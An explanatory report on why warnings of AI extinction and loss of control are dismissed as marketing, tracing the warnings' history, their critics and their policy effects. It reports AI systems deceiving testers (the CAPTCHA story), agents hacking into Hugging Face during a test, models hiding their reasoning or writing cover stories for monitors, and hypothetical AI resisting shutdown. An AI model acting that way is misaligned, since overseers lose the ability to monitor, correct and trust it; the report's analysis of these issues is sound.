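# Why AI risk warnings are dismissed as marketing, and why they have changed policy so little

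## What are the warnings about AI, and who gives them?

For more than seventy years, and far more often since 2023, people have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill humanity or permanently take control from it. This danger is usually called existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The people giving the warning include Nobel laureates, campaigners and the heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many commentators and politicians dismiss the warnings as a sales pitch, a bid for favourable rules or a distraction from damage that AI already does. Governments have discussed the danger at length but passed few binding rules about it.

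### What people fear, and why

Most of the warnings concern what researchers call loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. These scenarios vary in severity, and some experts think the worst could leave humanity marginalized or extinct.

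Developers train an AI model on data and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour, and they cannot fully predict the result. The model may end up with a goal they did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that was trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The worry is about a system with the same sort of fault that can also make long plans, deceive the people checking on it and resist shutdown, since a shutdown would keep it from its goal.

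Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there are few cases in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and his co-authors judged that existing systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not enough to allow loss of control. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was pointing to early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were "an imminent concern".

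### A short history of the warnings

The idea that machines could take control is older than the computer. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) traces it to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which the mathematician Alan Turing later cited. In a 1951 talk, quoted by Information Age, Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Two other founders of the field, the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, raised similar concerns. There was no AI industry at the time, so none of them had an AI product to sell.

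In May 2014, four scientists warned in a newspaper article that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used a new Johnny Depp film to introduce the subject. Their examples of existing AI were self-driving cars, Siri and a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The University of Cambridge (2014), where three of the four advised a centre for the study of existential risk, described the article as a call for more research.

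The demands grew in March 2023, a week or so after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they did not do so quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, outside audits and legal liability for harm caused by AI. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Among the signatories, The Decoder highlighted Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three DeepMind employees and, more surprisingly, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models.

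Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a far shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The non-profit wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to let experts see how many others shared them. Because the statement proposed no policy, people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. Hinton and Bengio did, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included a US congressman, a former United Nations disarmament chief, the climate writer Bill McKibben and professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Executives of Microsoft and Google signed, but those of Meta did not, as a post announcing the *Statement on AI Extinction* noted at the time.

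In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than a pause and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at almost every mental task. The ban was to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, among the first signatories. The statement later passed 134,000 signatures. The signatories read the demand differently. Russell, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety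 measures.

The starkest recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Hinton had invited him to give three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the coming three years. He meant that AI systems would run things on Earth the way humans do now, and that anyone trying to stop them would have as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, though a takeover in his sense could fall short of extinction. Even without deaths, he said, it would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty".

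### Who is speaking

The people who have warned about AI in signed statements and lectures fall into roughly four groups, and the suspicion that their warnings are marketing is more plausible for some groups than for others.

Independent academics earn their living from universities. Hinton is an emeritus professor at Toronto, Bengio a professor in Montreal, and Russell a professor at Berkeley. But Hinton worked for Google until the spring of 2023, and left at about the time he began to warn the public.

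Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety write the open letters about AI risk and collect the signatures. They don't sell AI, but they have links to people who have invested in it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025).

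Company leaders attract most of the distrust because they warn about technology they are building. In the October 2026 prospectus for its initial public offering, Anthropic warned investors in unusually formal terms that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

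Current and former employees of AI companies also give warnings. The researcher Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and stayed in his job, agreed with it. In a post quoted in The State of AI, he wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

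Some people, such as Christiano, don't fit neatly into one group. He used to work at OpenAI, later led research at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. In an interview reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he insisted that he speaks as a private citizen and urged the companies to halt work on better training algorithms because thieves could too easily steal the results. OpenAI has little to gain from that advice, but a reader who knew only about his board seat might group him with company leaders.

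### "Doomer" and "p(doom)"

People who expect an AI catastrophe are often called "doomers", a mostly pejorative label that covers people with little in common. Opponents have used it for both Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and founder of a small research institute. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and runs a company that builds AI. Yudkowsky puts the chance above 95% and wants everyone to stop building it.

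Those percentages are estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The term began as jargon on an internet forum around 2009 and spread to newspapers in 2023. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a figure below 0.01% in 2024, at the opposite end of the scale from Yudkowsky's.

Estimates of the chance of "doom" are easy to overinterpret because they measure different things. "Doom" may mean extinction or only a lost future, the period may be one year or a century, and the estimate may or may not assume that somebody builds superintelligence. Christiano has given several estimates. In 2023 he gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of extinction. In Toronto he said "something like a coin flip" for a takeover within three years, if development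 went on as fast as possible. A few days later he gave about 10% for the coming year. These figures do not contradict each other, since he was estimating something different each time. Hinton, however, has given two answers to the same question. His own impression is more than 50%, but his estimate is 10–20% once he allows for everything else, including the views of others. Surveys of researchers at least use the same wording and period for every respondent.

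### Three ways to dismiss a warning

People who dismiss a warning about AI may mean that the speaker is insincere, that the claim is false, or that it distracts from the harm AI already does through bias, surveillance, fraud or lost work. They often raise these objections together, but any one of them can be true without the others.

A warning about AI can be insincere, false or distracting, and any one of these can be true without the others. Suppose the head of an AI company tells a parliament that her next model could escape human control. If she does not believe it and only wants investors to think the model is powerful, her warning is insincere, but the danger may still be real and the parliament may still have ample time for its other work. If she believes it but has misjudged the model, the warning is honest but false, and it need not crowd out anything else. If she is honest and right,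 but the members shelve a bill on biased hiring software to hold hearings about her model, the only thing wrong with the warning is that it distracts them.

Critics of these warnings raise different objections. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but it does not question the motives of those who warn about them, and it recommends that governments keep monitoring. Other critics say the warnings distract from present harms, a complaint that was loudest after the pause letter. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how researchers who study AI's social effects objected that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of harms the industry was already causing. The disagreement was largely about emphasis, since the letter also mentioned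 propaganda and lost jobs and cited some of the objectors' own work in its first footnote.

The marketing charge is the claim that people make or amplify warnings of AI catastrophe because the warnings benefit the companies that sell AI. It is usually an accusation of insincerity, but a company can also amplify the fears of a researcher who is sincere. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics want only an admission that talk of existential risk helps technology companies "regardless of the validity of that concern". Testing a speaker's sincerity requires looking at motives and conduct. Whether the warnings are true depends on the technology, and whether they are a distraction depends on how legislators, journalists and funders actually spend their time and money.

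### How much a warning changes

Policy responses also vary in strength, and treating a summit and a ban as equivalent makes it impossible to say whether a warning achieved much. The table lists five levels of policy effect, from weakest to strongest. Several examples come from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how governments and companies treat loss of control.

| Level | What counts | Example |
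|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention | Officials discuss the danger or ask for advice about it | Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the review series that Bengio and colleagues write |
| 2. Formal proposals | A bill, draft rule or official recommendation reaches people who could adopt it | The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which raises loss of control |
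| 3. Voluntary commitments | Companies promise precautions that no law obliges them to take | Google DeepMind's promise to test its models for abilities that could help "undermine human control" |
| 4. Legal duties to disclose | A law makes companies report what they know or what went wrong | California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), under which frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, including loss of control |
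| 5. Legal limits on development or release | A law forbids or restricts building or releasing certain systems | The moratorium that the pause letter asked governments to impose: a demand, not a law |

With no AI law in force at the fifth level to cite, the pause letter pointed to laws on human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes. Some AI rules fall between two rows. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which the companies it covers must assess and reduce. This requires more than disclosure but does not forbid any particular model in advance.

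## Who calls the warnings marketing, and what do they argue?

The charge that AI risk warnings are marketing took its present form in May 2023, when company leaders signed the one-sentence statement about extinction. It resurfaced in April 2026, around the time Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too capable for general release, and again in September, when Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of recklessness. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported an audience of 100 million people for his posts. Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," but within about a week writers on the left and the right were suggesting that it was something close to one.

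The charge that the warnings are marketing combines four claims about what a warning does for an AI company: it advertises the product, attracts investors and staff, invites rules that shut out smaller rivals, and draws attention away from present harms. Few critics make all four claims, and some of the arguments for them conflict.

### Criti-hype

The idea behind the charge is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, published *You're Doing It Wrong*, an essay aimed more at critics of technology than at companies. He complained that critics often accept and spread inflated claims about a technology's power. He called this "criti-hype", which *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype".

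*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, discusses US senator Jeff Merkley's worry that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The paper objects that the software can't read emotions reliably. A politician who warns about its accuracy endorses the manufacturer's claims, and may help it sell the software in other places where nobody protects people from its mistakes. Lawmakers then regulate "wishful worries" about a mythical product and neglect the "actual agonies" that the real one causes.

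Nobody in this example is lying, and Merkley had nothing to sell. But the criti-hype argument works here only because the software doesn't do what its makers say. People disagree about whether a future AI system could escape human control, so anyone who dismisses a warning about that as criti-hype has already assumed it couldn't.

The term for critics who accept industry claims without question soon spread, including to the industry itself. In February 2023 LeCun (2023), a senior figure at Meta, recommended Vinsel's essay as an "excellent paper" about work that magnifies "the imagined dangers of a new technology". That June, the Vice podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as a guest, applied the term to AI doom.

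### Warnings as advertisements

Most customers can't judge how capable an AI model is, and they discount its maker's praise. An engineer's fear of the model is more persuasive because it looks like an admission against the company's interest. Newspapers also report it for free.

The classic statement of this claim comes from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing." He argued that extinction is the long-term fear, but that businesses, government agencies and schools are moved today by the fear of falling behind if they don't adopt AI. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, joked, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails."

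The best concrete case for calling the warnings marketing comes from a system card, a document in which a company describes a new model's training and failures. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how the model tricked a hired worker into solving a CAPTCHA. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the card left out the testers' prompts and interventions, which made the model look far more independent than it was. OpenAI had volunteered the story, and famous authors such as Yuval Noah Harari later repeated it. The omission suggests marketing, but it could also have been careless.

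If warnings work as advertisements, we should expect companies to choose frightening descriptions of their models over equally accurate but dull ones, and to leave out details that make a model look less impressive. Hearing a warning should make people think the product is more capable and make them more willing to buy it. Companies should also use fear in their paid advertising.

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, has evidence on that last prediction that counts against his own argument. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the examples he gives, AI organizes a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. A company might use fear with journalists and investors but show everyday uses in its television ads, though that is a narrower claim than "fear sells". In a passage that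 Willison (2026) posted in August, Amodei mentioned that some people wanted Anthropic to run a glossy campaign "with a positive spin", so at least those people did not think the company's existing message was good marketing.

### Warnings as a pitch to investors and staff

AI companies spend enormous sums on a business that Serazio considers still speculative, so their investors are paying mostly for its future. That future is worth more if the technology matters more, and a technology that could decide whether humanity survives would matter more than any other. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work "is maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) makes the same point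 about stories of "rogue" AI agents, which he thinks win press coverage and impress investors.

By October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering share sales that could value them at around a trillion dollars, and Serazio linked the warnings to those sales. He wrote that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and argued that it helps the sale whether or not the speaker intends it to. He didn't accuse anyone of lying, so proof that Coxon or Amodei is sincere would not rebut his claim. The claim is narrow, though, because it leaves open whether the warning is true.

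*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of how warnings could work as marketing. Ordinary hype fades when the product arrives and disappoints people. "Deep hype" can last for years because it attaches to a promise too vague and distant for anyone to check. The paper's example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Stories of catastrophe sustain this hype as well as stories of abundance do, since both lead investors to expect something enormous. Venture capitalists are an ideal audience because they back many unprofitable companies in the hope of one huge return. Existential risk also lets them describe an extreme gamble as a duty to humanity.

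According to the same paper, danger can create a market for a second product. Altman also has a stake in Worldcoin, which offers an identity and payments system for a world full of AI, so he is selling both the problem and a remedy.

The theory is coherent, but the paper is based on a reading of public statements and documents. It doesn't measure whether talk of extinction brought in any money that talk of profits would not have. It also takes for granted that AGI is not technically feasible, and much of the argument depends on that.

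Critics say less about whether warnings help AI companies recruit staff. Warnings could attract ambitious researchers who want to work on whatever will decide humanity's future, and people worried about AI who want to be at the companies building it. Calo comes closest to this argument when he writes that treating AI as an existential threat "elevates the status of the people closest to AI".

If the warnings are marketing, they should cluster before funding rounds and share sales. Companies should present the danger as a selling point in private pitches to investors, and not just include it in the list of risks that lawyers require. A company's value should hold up or rise after its leaders issue a warning, and companies that warn should find it easier to hire than rivals that don't. People with nothing to sell should be less worried about AI than people who own shares in AI companies.

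### Warnings as a way to shape the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests. Licences, audits and safety tests cost roughly the same for a company of fifty people as for one of five thousand, so they hurt the small company more. If lawmakers believe that only a handful of firms understand the danger, they will ask those firms to help draft the rules.

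Bode gives the clearest version of the argument in *Selling You The End Of The World*. He thinks executives want to "scare lawmakers into passing regulation they get to write". Such rules, he says, would leave surveillance and environmental damage alone while "making life harder on smaller or foreign companies". Calo noticed that Altman signed the extinction statement and also warned the European Union that OpenAI might leave if EU rules became too burdensome. Calo took this as a sign of the sort of regulation Altman had in mind.

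This claim can be tested fairly precisely against the text of laws and bills. If it is right, companies that warn about AI risk will support rules whose costs fall on competitors, such as licensing schemes or limits on foreign models. They will oppose liability, privacy and labour rules that would cost them money, and abandon a safety bill once it binds them too. The loudest opponents of safety bills will be small developers. Evidence that large companies favour "regulation" in general proves little either way.

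### Warnings as a distraction from present harms

Most critics on the left care mainly about the last claim. On the day the extinction statement appeared, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Baker said it distracted the public and regulators from exploited labour, stolen data and the climate damage caused by computing.

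Calo argued that a company would want this because fixing biased or error-prone systems takes staff and money, which shareholders dislike. He predicted that "mitigating" extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops with philosophers and donations to friendly computer science departments. To the objection that society can deal with both, he answered that money and attention are finite in practice, and noted that even the statement said extinction risk should be a "priority".

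Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said at the time that ignoring present harms would also be reckless. The disagreement is partly about whether the amount of attention AI gets is fixed. A frightening story might crowd out one about biased software, or it might make editors want more AI stories of every kind. Researchers have since tested this in experiments.

Branko Marcetic adds in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that overstating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. He says people who don't know the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes. If he is right, exaggerated warnings both distract from harm and cause some of it.

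#### The tobacco comparison

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes the most developed historical argument for the distraction claim. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which follows automated decision-making in Europe. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss scientific findings that threatened their business. They decided to ask for more research rather than deny the science outright, and "more research is needed" became the standard reply of industries under threat. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have reversed this strategy by flooding the debate with future dangers, whereas tobacco companies sowed doubt about current ones. He adds that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophes.

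His evidence comes from events in Brussels and Washington. Official papers on AI from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks. The pause letter appeared in March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

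This shows the order of events but not what caused them. Von der Leyen could have softened the Act because she feared Europe would fall behind, or because member states pressured her. Kayser-Bril also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were only two of its many signatories. He says executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, and he does not claim there was a plot.

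Five years earlier, Yampolskiy (2021) had used tobacco to argue the reverse in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who takes existential risk very seriously, expected people in the AI industry to deny the danger, as cigarette and oil companies had denied the dangers of their products. Salaries, stock options and reputations in the AI industry depended on unobstructed development, and admitting the danger might bring regulation or even a ban.

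So the same analogy was used to predict denial in 2021 and to explain alarm in 2026. Self-interest can't explain both unless someone specifies which interest prevails, and when. Kayser-Bril offers part of an answer. He cites a March 2026 trial in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction, a defence tobacco companies once used. Perhaps companies express doubt about harms that a court can make them pay for, and alarm about harms that have no victims yet. That would be a stronger, testable version of the charge. His example only partly fits it, though, because Meta's executives did not sign the extinction statement.

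If the distraction claim is right, lawmakers and journalists should also spend less time on bias, surveillance and lost work when extinction is in the news. Funding for work on these harms should fall too, and bills that address them should stall or be narrowed after prominent warnings.

### One charge, several camps

The best-known book-length version of this argument is *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They told KQED that "doomers" and "boosters" (people who expect AI to bring a golden age) are two sides of one coin. In their view, both groups have an almost religious faith in the technology, and according to Scroll.in, they conclude that this faith lets technology companies keep control of AI's future. Bender and Hanna also propose a test of sincerity in a passage that Eye magazine quotes. They say people who cared about humanity's future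 would be fighting to cut carbon emissions, but instead there is a rush to build models that use more and more energy. The test has some force against company leaders but little against campaigners who want the companies to stop building such models.

Critics on the right suspect a political motive as much as a commercial one. Two days after Coxon's posts, Stauffer (2026) wrote in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. She noted that Coxon had spent only six weeks at Anthropic, after nearly three years at OpenAI. Bolt (2026) cast doubt on the resignation in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published the same day on the conservative site Townhall.

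People who invest in AI have their own reasons to reject the warnings. The investor Marc Andreessen, like the people who worry about AGI, thinks it is possible, but he expects "radical abundance", according to Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. His optimism is a problem for the claim that the warnings are advertising, because if a company can promise limitless power and prosperity, it isn't obvious why it would add the risk of death. The critics' best answer is that warning of the danger makes the claims about AI's power believable.

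These camps contradict each other most plainly about regulation. Stauffer fears that warnings will lead to it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which compares the companies' message to a scare tactic first named in the 1970s, says the message helps "keep regulators at bay". Bode thinks companies want regulation, provided they write the rules. His view and the institute's can be reconciled if companies want weak rules to prevent strong ones. Stauffer's view is hard to reconcile with theirs, since she fears the rules that the other two think the warnings prevent.

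Critics also disagree about whether the people giving the warnings are sincere. Calo knows many of the people who signed the extinction statement and thinks most are "genuinely concerned". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff mocked them in PopSci for shouting "hold me back!" while they carry on, but conceded that most of them mean well. Bode distinguishes spooked engineers from calculating executives. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators, whatever their intentions. That may well be true, but it would apply equally to insiders who say AI is safe.

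Companies have no obvious way to escape the suspicion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that if they promise AI will transform people's lives, they sound like salesmen, and if they say it will become vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it. Because the charge can be made whatever a company says, it is not much use, and the predictions above matter more than any executive's tone.

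Some of the sharpest objections to the marketing charge come from the left itself. The day after Seymour's essay, Leigh Phillips replied in Jacobin with *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which calls for organized labour and state regulation to confront the dangers together, without "demonizing whistleblowers as tech bros". Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, argue that calling AI a scam leaves critics badly prepared for what it is doing. They point to officials revoking visas after AI tools flagged people's speech, and to a growing jobs crisis. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* takes the companies at their word and uses their warnings as a case against the product.

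### Doubting the danger, not the motive

A separate group of sceptics thinks the warnings are mistaken, whatever the speakers' motives. Gary Marcus is one of them. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman spoke about the dangers of AGI, and Marcus testified that "we're not that close" to it, as Belsunces Gonçalves recounts. Yet Marcus had signed the pause letter, which also covered dangers that don't depend on superintelligence.

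The computer scientist Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He says nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. The companies answer that their models will help design better successors, which Newport calls a recycled idea from the 1960s and "a rhetorical crutch". This dispute is at least empirical, because researchers can measure how much AI speeds up AI research regardless of anyone's sincerity.

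Newport also objects to how AI companies behave, and in *Dear AI Companies* he coined "doom trolling" to describe those that pose as reluctant guardians of an inevitable technology. He wants them to act like ordinary consumer firms, which explain what a product is for, justify its cost and promise that it won't destroy anyone. That advice is sound if he is right about the danger, but otherwise companies would be making a promise they can't keep.

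Other writers doubt the danger because it resembles older stories. An essay for the Social Science Research Council treats the AI apocalypse as "repressed ancient anxieties" in modern form, of more interest to students of culture than to policymakers. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry imposed the story on everyone. The industry can't have started the fear, which is older than the industry. It is more plausible that the industry now gives the fear the most publicity. Neither the fear's origin nor who promotes it determines whether it is justified.

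### Academic work on hype and on scepticism

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as any claim about a system's performance or abilities that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support. Empirical support means reproducible experiments whose results hold outside the original setting. Forecasts that AI will kill everyone or cure every disease fail this demanding standard, as does a flat assurance that AI could never escape control. But a careful, repeatable experiment in which a model deceives its testers would pass, even if the company used it for publicity. The paper also assigns much of the blame for hype to researchers, not just to salespeople.

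Others look at language and emotion. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that describing software in human terms helps create the false impressions that hype depends on. Muniesa (2026), in *Hype, Paranoia, and the Fascist Propensity in Tech*, points out that hype can consist of alarm as well as excitement and draws on the fear of being left behind. That is close to Calo's explanation of why doom might sell software to a school. In NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* (2024), Vinsel scolds critical academics for studying fashionable new technologies that hardly anyone uses yet, when older ones are hurting people now.

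Researchers have also studied the opposite question of why people refuse to worry about AI risk. Yampolskiy sorted the objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The causes of scepticism he lists include ignorance of the literature, a tendency to attack straw men, and conflicts of interest. He compares outright "deniers" to people who reject climate science. The comparison is shaky, because climate science rests on extensive measurements. Yampolskiy partly concedes this by classing doubt about future superintelligent systems as scepticism rather than denial, since nobody can test a system that doesn't exist.

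His list includes the complaint that short-term problems deserve priority, an early form of the distraction claim. But it has no heading for the idea that companies might exaggerate the danger to profit from it. In 2021 he was troubled by a different conflict of interest, the industry's motive to keep quiet about the danger.

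## Does the evidence support the marketing charge?

Yampolskiy's forecast that the industry would keep quiet about the danger was mostly right about its richest companies. In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what the heads of the biggest technology companies had said about AI and human extinction. Almost all of them had dismissed the idea or avoided it.

### What executives have said, and when

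Lovely reasoned that if talk of extinction served the technology industry, the people with the most to gain would promote it hardest. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms when he wrote. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, had grown about eightfold in value in two years, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". Among the people then running these companies, only Elon Musk had said outright that AI could end humanity.

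Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. So at least one executive thought the warnings were bad for business.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the technology industry as a whole invented the fear, but weaker evidence against a narrower charge about AI start-ups. Microsoft and Nvidia earn large profits from existing products, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to convince investors of their future prospects. Frightening talk might help a start-up do that but only worry Microsoft's customers.

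Lovely's comparison over time is a better answer to the narrower version. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI then needed more money every year, so if Altman had been using fear to raise it, his warnings should have increased. But by November 2023 he was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and his September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI mentioned only one downside, disruption to jobs. Amodei published 14,000 words that October on how well things could go, partly to shake off his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thinks both men had come under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, and that the fear of regulation probably mattered most.

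Lovely largely agreed, though, when a reader of his article objected that OpenAI began as a safety organization, and that Altman's conduct fits someone who hyped the danger to win funding and support, then played it down once safety got in the way of profit. He said OpenAI had gained the most from this kind of hype, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015. In the article, Lovely had already allowed that AI companies might once have needed "doomsday fears to lure investors and engineers", though he said they no longer did.

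Altman's record up to 2024 therefore fits two explanations, and in both of them commercial success led him to warn less. He may have been a sincere founder who became more optimistic because of the money, or an opportunist who stopped talking about AI risk when it was no longer useful to him.

The warnings resumed in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Altman later praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Amodei called for binding regulation and wrote that "the risks are clearly here", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at the time, so the critics were right that warnings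 would cluster before share sales.

But the companies also had something new to warn about. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A company about to sell shares also has reasons to reassure people. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both firms as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. The timing of the warnings fits the marketing charge but is poor evidence for it, since the summer's events would have prompted warnings at the same time even without a marketing motive.

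### What employees believe privately

An executive's public statements are a poor guide to what he believes, because he makes them to the people he is supposedly selling to. Lovely asked an employee of one of the leading AI companies whether the founders took the danger seriously. The employee, who had discussed it privately with "basically everyone relevant", replied that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". This is some evidence that the founders are sincere, but it comes from one unnamed person vouching for the bosses.

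On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) published much more testimony in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

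The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Developers used to check a model partly by reading the reasoning it wrote out before it acted. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

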